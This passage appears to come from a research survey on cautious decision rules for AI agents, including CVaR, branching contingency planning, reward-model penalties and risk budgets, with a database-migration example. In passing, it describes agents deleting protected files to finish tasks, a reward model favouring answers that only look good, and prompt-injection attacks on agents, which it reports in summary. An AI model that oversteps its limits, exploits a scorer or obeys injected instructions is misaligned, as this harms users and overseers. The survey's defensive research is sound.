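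They tested this with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from 2024, and trained the second network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then tested the same network on harder mathematics problems (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The table shows accuracy with 512 samples, with the best accuracy at any number of samples in brackets.

| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Reward model and penalty |
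|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% (79.3%) | 80.3% (81.3%) | 81.1% (82.6%) |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% (11.5%) | 11.9% (13.6%) | 10.1% (12.3%) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% (17.3%) | 22.1% (22.9%) | 11.0% (18.5%) |

On GSM8K, adding the penalty raised accuracy at 512 samples by 9.6 percentage points. Using the penalty alone, which means picking the most ordinary answer without the reward model's score, gave almost the same result, so most of the gain came from avoiding unusual answers. On the other two tests, the penalty worked better without the reward model. Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model was unreliable on these harder problems and favoured answers that only looked good.

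Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, incorrect answer first out of 1,000. That answer did not end with the final answer in the required format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. In another example, a short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first.

Yu and colleagues varied the penalty's weight from 0, which uses only the reward model, to 1, which uses only the penalty. Accuracy on GSM8K with 512 samples was 72.5% at a weight of 0.2, 80.2% at 0.6, 81.0% at 0.8 and 79.8% at 1, so the exact weight mattered little between 0.6 and 1. A more accurate second network made the results slightly worse, because it also predicted the unusual answers well and so stopped flagging them.

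An agent that penalises unfamiliar answers because its scorer may misjudge them can end up choosing a more dangerous plan. If most of its drafts for the database migration resemble plan A, which changes the live database directly, the penalty would favour plan A over a draft that tests the backup first, simply because such drafts are rare.

### Planning when some outcomes are irreversible

In *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*, Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues (2026) directly test caution about the world. Their planner controls simulated robots and other moving objects using a learned world model, which turns each camera image into a short list of numbers and predicts how an action will change those numbers.

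The world model makes one prediction for each plan. If a robot crossing thin ice has an even chance of falling through, the model predicts a state midway between crossing safely and falling, which matches neither outcome and does not show that the robot might fall.

Chowdhury and colleagues illustrate the loss with an example in which time is measured in chunks of five actions. Crossing the ice takes 10 chunks, but half the time the robot falls and loses the whole episode of 50. The average is 30 chunks, so a detour that always takes 20 is better. A planner that uses only the average prediction can't distinguish this case from one in which the crossing is safe. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that any such planner loses a combined average of at least 10 chunks over the two cases, however many plans it considers.

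Their planner changes three things:

- It samples eight possible futures for each plan instead of predicting one.
- It scores each future by the estimated time to reach the goal, not by how close the robot ends up to it. A robot that has fallen through the ice may be close to the goal but will never reach it.
- It lets a plan *branch*. The planner pairs each plan with an alternative and divides the eight futures into two groups according to what the robot would observe after one or two chunks. Each group then continues with whichever plan is faster.

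Branching gives the planner a reason to gather information. In another example, two doors lead to the goal and one is locked at random. Guessing takes an average of 14 chunks. Walking to a switch that shows which door is locked and then using the open one takes 12. A planner that must fix all its actions in advance can't act on what the switch shows.

### Averaging the futures or using the worst ones

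Chowdhury and colleagues compared this planner with two simpler ones that don't branch. One averages the times over all the sampled futures, which amounts to minimising expected loss. The other uses CVaR and averages only the worst two of the eight. The table shows how often these three planners, and a fourth that predicts a single future, reached the goal.

| Task | One future | Average | CVaR | Average with branching |
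|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice patch | 77.5% | 98.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Cracked floor at one of two doors | 57.5% | 76.0% | 79.0% | 83.5% |
| Random pushes, nothing irreversible | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| One of two doors locked | 60.5% | 59.0% | 57.5% | 71.0% |
| Robot arm, narrow hazard | 67.5% | 79.0% | 78.0% | 92.0% |
| Robot arm, wide hazard | 69.0% | 66.5% | 63.0% | 90.5% |
| Pushing a block that can fall into a pit | 14.5% | 15.0% | 10.5% | 13.5% |
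| Pushing a block when the pusher can fall | 36.0% | 44.5% | 36.0% | 50.5% |
| Carrying a cube over a hole | 0% | 1.5% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Mean of the nine tasks | 53.6% | 60.0% | 58.1% | 66.8% |

Overall, selecting plans by CVaR did slightly worse than selecting them by the average. CVaR did better on the ice patch and the cracked floor, where the robot could take a safe route. Half of the overall difference comes from the task in which the pusher can fall. Most of the other differences are small compared with the variation between repeated runs, so the results don't show a clear advantage for either rule.

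The advantage of branching is less certain than the table suggests. Chowdhury and colleagues state that all these planners used eight futures, but on four tasks (the ice patch, the cracked floor and the two robot arm tasks), the figures for averaging are identical to those they report elsewhere for 32 futures. In a separate test of these four tasks with eight futures, averaging succeeded 88.9% of the time without branching and 91.4% with it. If those results replaced the four figures in the table, the mean for averaging would be 63.9%, and the advantage of branching would shrink from 6.8 points to 2.9.

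The smaller figure also fits their theory better. They prove that branching helps only if the robot can observe something useful before the irreversible outcome, and the robot arm gets no warning before it breaks. The locked-door task does meet this condition, and branching raised success on it from 59% to 87% when the researchers replaced the learned model with the true simulator.

The hazards in these tests were also common. A typical crossing failed half the time, so eight sampled futures had a 99.6% chance of including at least one failure. In the migration, the backup has only a 2% chance of being corrupt, so eight sampled futures would usually include no corrupt backup, and neither averaging nor CVaR could then account for that risk.

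Chowdhury and colleagues apply CVaR to the total time a plan takes, whereas Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, apply it at each step to the robot's uncertainty about its current situation. They then add up the results and average over what might happen later. Their method suits the migration, where the backup is already either sound or corrupt and the agent doesn't know which.

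Pariente and Indelman's approach also makes planning more reliable. Some earlier methods apply CVaR again at every future step, which can multiply estimation errors. If the planner considers the worst 10% of outcomes, the bound on the error can grow tenfold per step, or 100,000-fold over five steps. Pariente and Indelman prove that in their method, the error from sampling future steps doesn't depend on the level of caution. However, adding up a separate worst case for each step can exaggerate the danger. For example, one step might be dangerous only if the backup is corrupt and another only if it is sound, but the total would count both dangers.

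### Counting an irreversible failure at its full cost

Changing how the planner measured losses mattered much more than switching between the average and CVaR. Chowdhury and colleagues gave a planner without branching the same eight futures and changed only its estimate of the time to the goal. On the four tasks in the separate test, it succeeded 88.9% of the time with their estimate and 61.1% with a symmetric one, which assumes that going from one state to another takes as long as going back.

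A symmetric estimate cannot represent an irreversible failure. Falling through the ice takes at most one chunk, so the estimate implies that climbing back out also takes at most one. The time from the fallen state to the goal can then be at most one chunk longer than it was before the fall:

time from the fallen state ≤ 1 + time from the edge of the ice

Chowdhury and colleagues estimate the time it takes to get from one state to another, which can differ by direction. Training raises the estimate unless the recorded episodes show a quicker route. No recorded robot ever recovered from a fall, so the estimated time from a fallen state rises to about 50 chunks, the length of a whole episode, without anyone having to label falls as failures. The method could also treat a state as inescapable just because no recorded robot left it.

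A cautious decision rule may not help if the losses are wrong. Suppose the migration agent assumed that it could quickly undo the damage from a corrupt backup, and entered plan A's loss in that scenario as 3 hours instead of 100. Expected loss, the worst-case rule, minimax regret and info-gap robustness (with a requirement of 20 hours) would then all select plan A.

CVaR can partly make up for a poor measure of loss, but it can also lower success on other tasks. In tests with the true simulator, Chowdhury and colleagues also scored branching plans by the robot's distance from the goal over time. The robot fell through the ice in 17% of episodes with averaging and 4% with CVaR, but CVaR reduced success on the locked-door task from 87.5% to 55%. When they instead scored plans by the expected time to the goal, with a very large penalty for falling, averaging succeeded in every episode on the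 ice and 87% of the time with the locked door.

The planner also performed fairly well when the hazard was more likely than in its training data. Raising the chance of failure on a typical crossing from 50% to 75% reduced success from 99.5% to 93.5% on the ice patch and from 92% to 87.5% on the narrow robot arm hazard. The paper doesn't report this test for CVaR, so we can't tell whether more caution would have helped.

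Predicting more futures improved success more than searching more plans. Chowdhury and colleagues gave the single-future planner at least 20 times as many candidate plans, so that its planning time matched the full planner's. Its average success rate over four tasks rose only from 59.6% to 61.8%, compared with 81.4% for the full planner. But sampling more futures stopped helping after a point, with a success rate of 91.4% for eight futures and 87.9% for 32.

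All these tests took place in simulation. On the tasks with a block or a cube, the planner did badly even when the researchers removed the hazard, so better risk scoring could not have helped much. The results may not carry over to a language agent, whose world model has to predict the effects of commands and messages instead of movements.

### What tests of language agents have measured

No published experiment appears to compare selection by average, CVaR, worst case and regret on the same set of plans from a language agent. The closest studies each use one of these rules or test something related.

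PlanU, the planner from Deng and colleagues, comes closest to having the information needed for cautious selection. It stores 50 points from the distribution of returns for each action, but by default it selects actions mainly by their average return. The paper also suggests adding the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles to the average, which would favour actions with uncertain results, the opposite of what a cautious rule would do.

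Deng and colleagues tested PlanU on block-stacking tasks in which 20% of actions failed at random. With GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, it solved 65% of the tasks whose shortest solution took six steps. A similar planner that assumes the most frequent result of each action solved 34%. On a travel-planning test with simulated delays, PlanU completed 38% of tasks and the next-best method completed 23%.

These results show that an agent benefits from planning for random outcomes, but they don't show whether it should be more cautious than an agent that maximizes its average outcome. A failed action in the block-stacking tasks left the blocks where they were, so the agent could try again and had no irreversible loss to avoid.

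Other systems also use averages or looser instructions. The robot planner in *EMPIRIC* (2026) tests each plan in several versions of its simulator and picks the one with the highest estimated probability of success. If that probability is too low, it revises the plan or runs an experiment first. The planning agent in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (2026) is prompted to prefer a lower-risk action when the predicted risk is high, unless the available information justifies the risk, so the language model decides how much caution is appropriate. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (2025) uses CVaR to choose which AI agents to combine for a task, rather than which plan one agent should follow.

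#### Picking the safest candidate

Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, built a system that selects actions partly for safety. It addresses cases where an agent causes harm by pursuing its goal too single-mindedly, such as deleting protected files to complete more of a task. The system first has a language model write three to five safety constraints for the task. It then samples several candidate actions, has the model combine and modify them, and uses GPT-4o to select the one that best balances safety and effectiveness. If every candidate breaks the constraints, the agent stops, which is its fallback, like plan C in the migration.

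With GPT-4 as the agent, one defence reduced the rate of unsafe behaviour in tasks with simulated tools from 22.2% to 7.0%, while helpfulness fell only slightly, from 7.57 to 7.28. Another defence had the same rate of unsafe behaviour but reduced helpfulness to 4.17.

Selection among candidates may not account for most of this improvement. When Wan and colleagues kept the written constraints but removed the search over candidates, the rate of unsafe behaviour was 2.1% with GPT-4 and 7.1% with GPT-3.5, compared with 22.2% and 31.7% with no defence. A language model judged the safety of the results, and it may miss the same risks as the model that selected the actions.

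#### A budget for severe outcomes

In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) use an action's worst outcomes to decide whether an agent may take it. Their system samples several possible outputs of the action, estimates how dangerous each one is, and averages the worst, giving more weight to the more dangerous ones. CVaR is the special case in which all the outputs in the worst fraction count equally.

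The action is acceptable if this average fits within the agent's remaining risk budget. Suppose the agent started with a budget of 10 and earlier steps have used 4. The next action has a 95% chance of causing no harm and a 5% chance of causing 60 units. Its average harm over all outcomes is 3, which would fit within the remaining 6, but its CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes is 30, so the system would not accept it as it stands. The budget covers the whole task, so an action that is acceptable early on may be rejected after several risky steps.

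Pan and colleagues tested the system against prompt injections, in which an attacker inserts instructions for the agent. With Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, the success rate fell from 88% to 44% for direct attacks and from 46% to 14% for attacks hidden in data that the agent read. Performance without an attack rose slightly, from 55.5% to 58.25%. These figures compare the full system with an undefended agent, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from using the worst outcomes instead of the average.

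#### A test on the same plans

Researchers could compare the decision rules by holding an agent's plans, simulated futures and estimated losses fixed and changing only the rule used for the final choice. PlanU's stored distributions would be enough to compare the average with CVaR and with the worst stored outcome, but not with minimax regret, because they don't show which results of different actions belong to the same scenario. To calculate regret, the agent would have to test every plan in the same set of futures. The tasks would also need some rare, irreversible failures, since the choice between the average and a more cautious rule matters most when a severe loss is unlikely.
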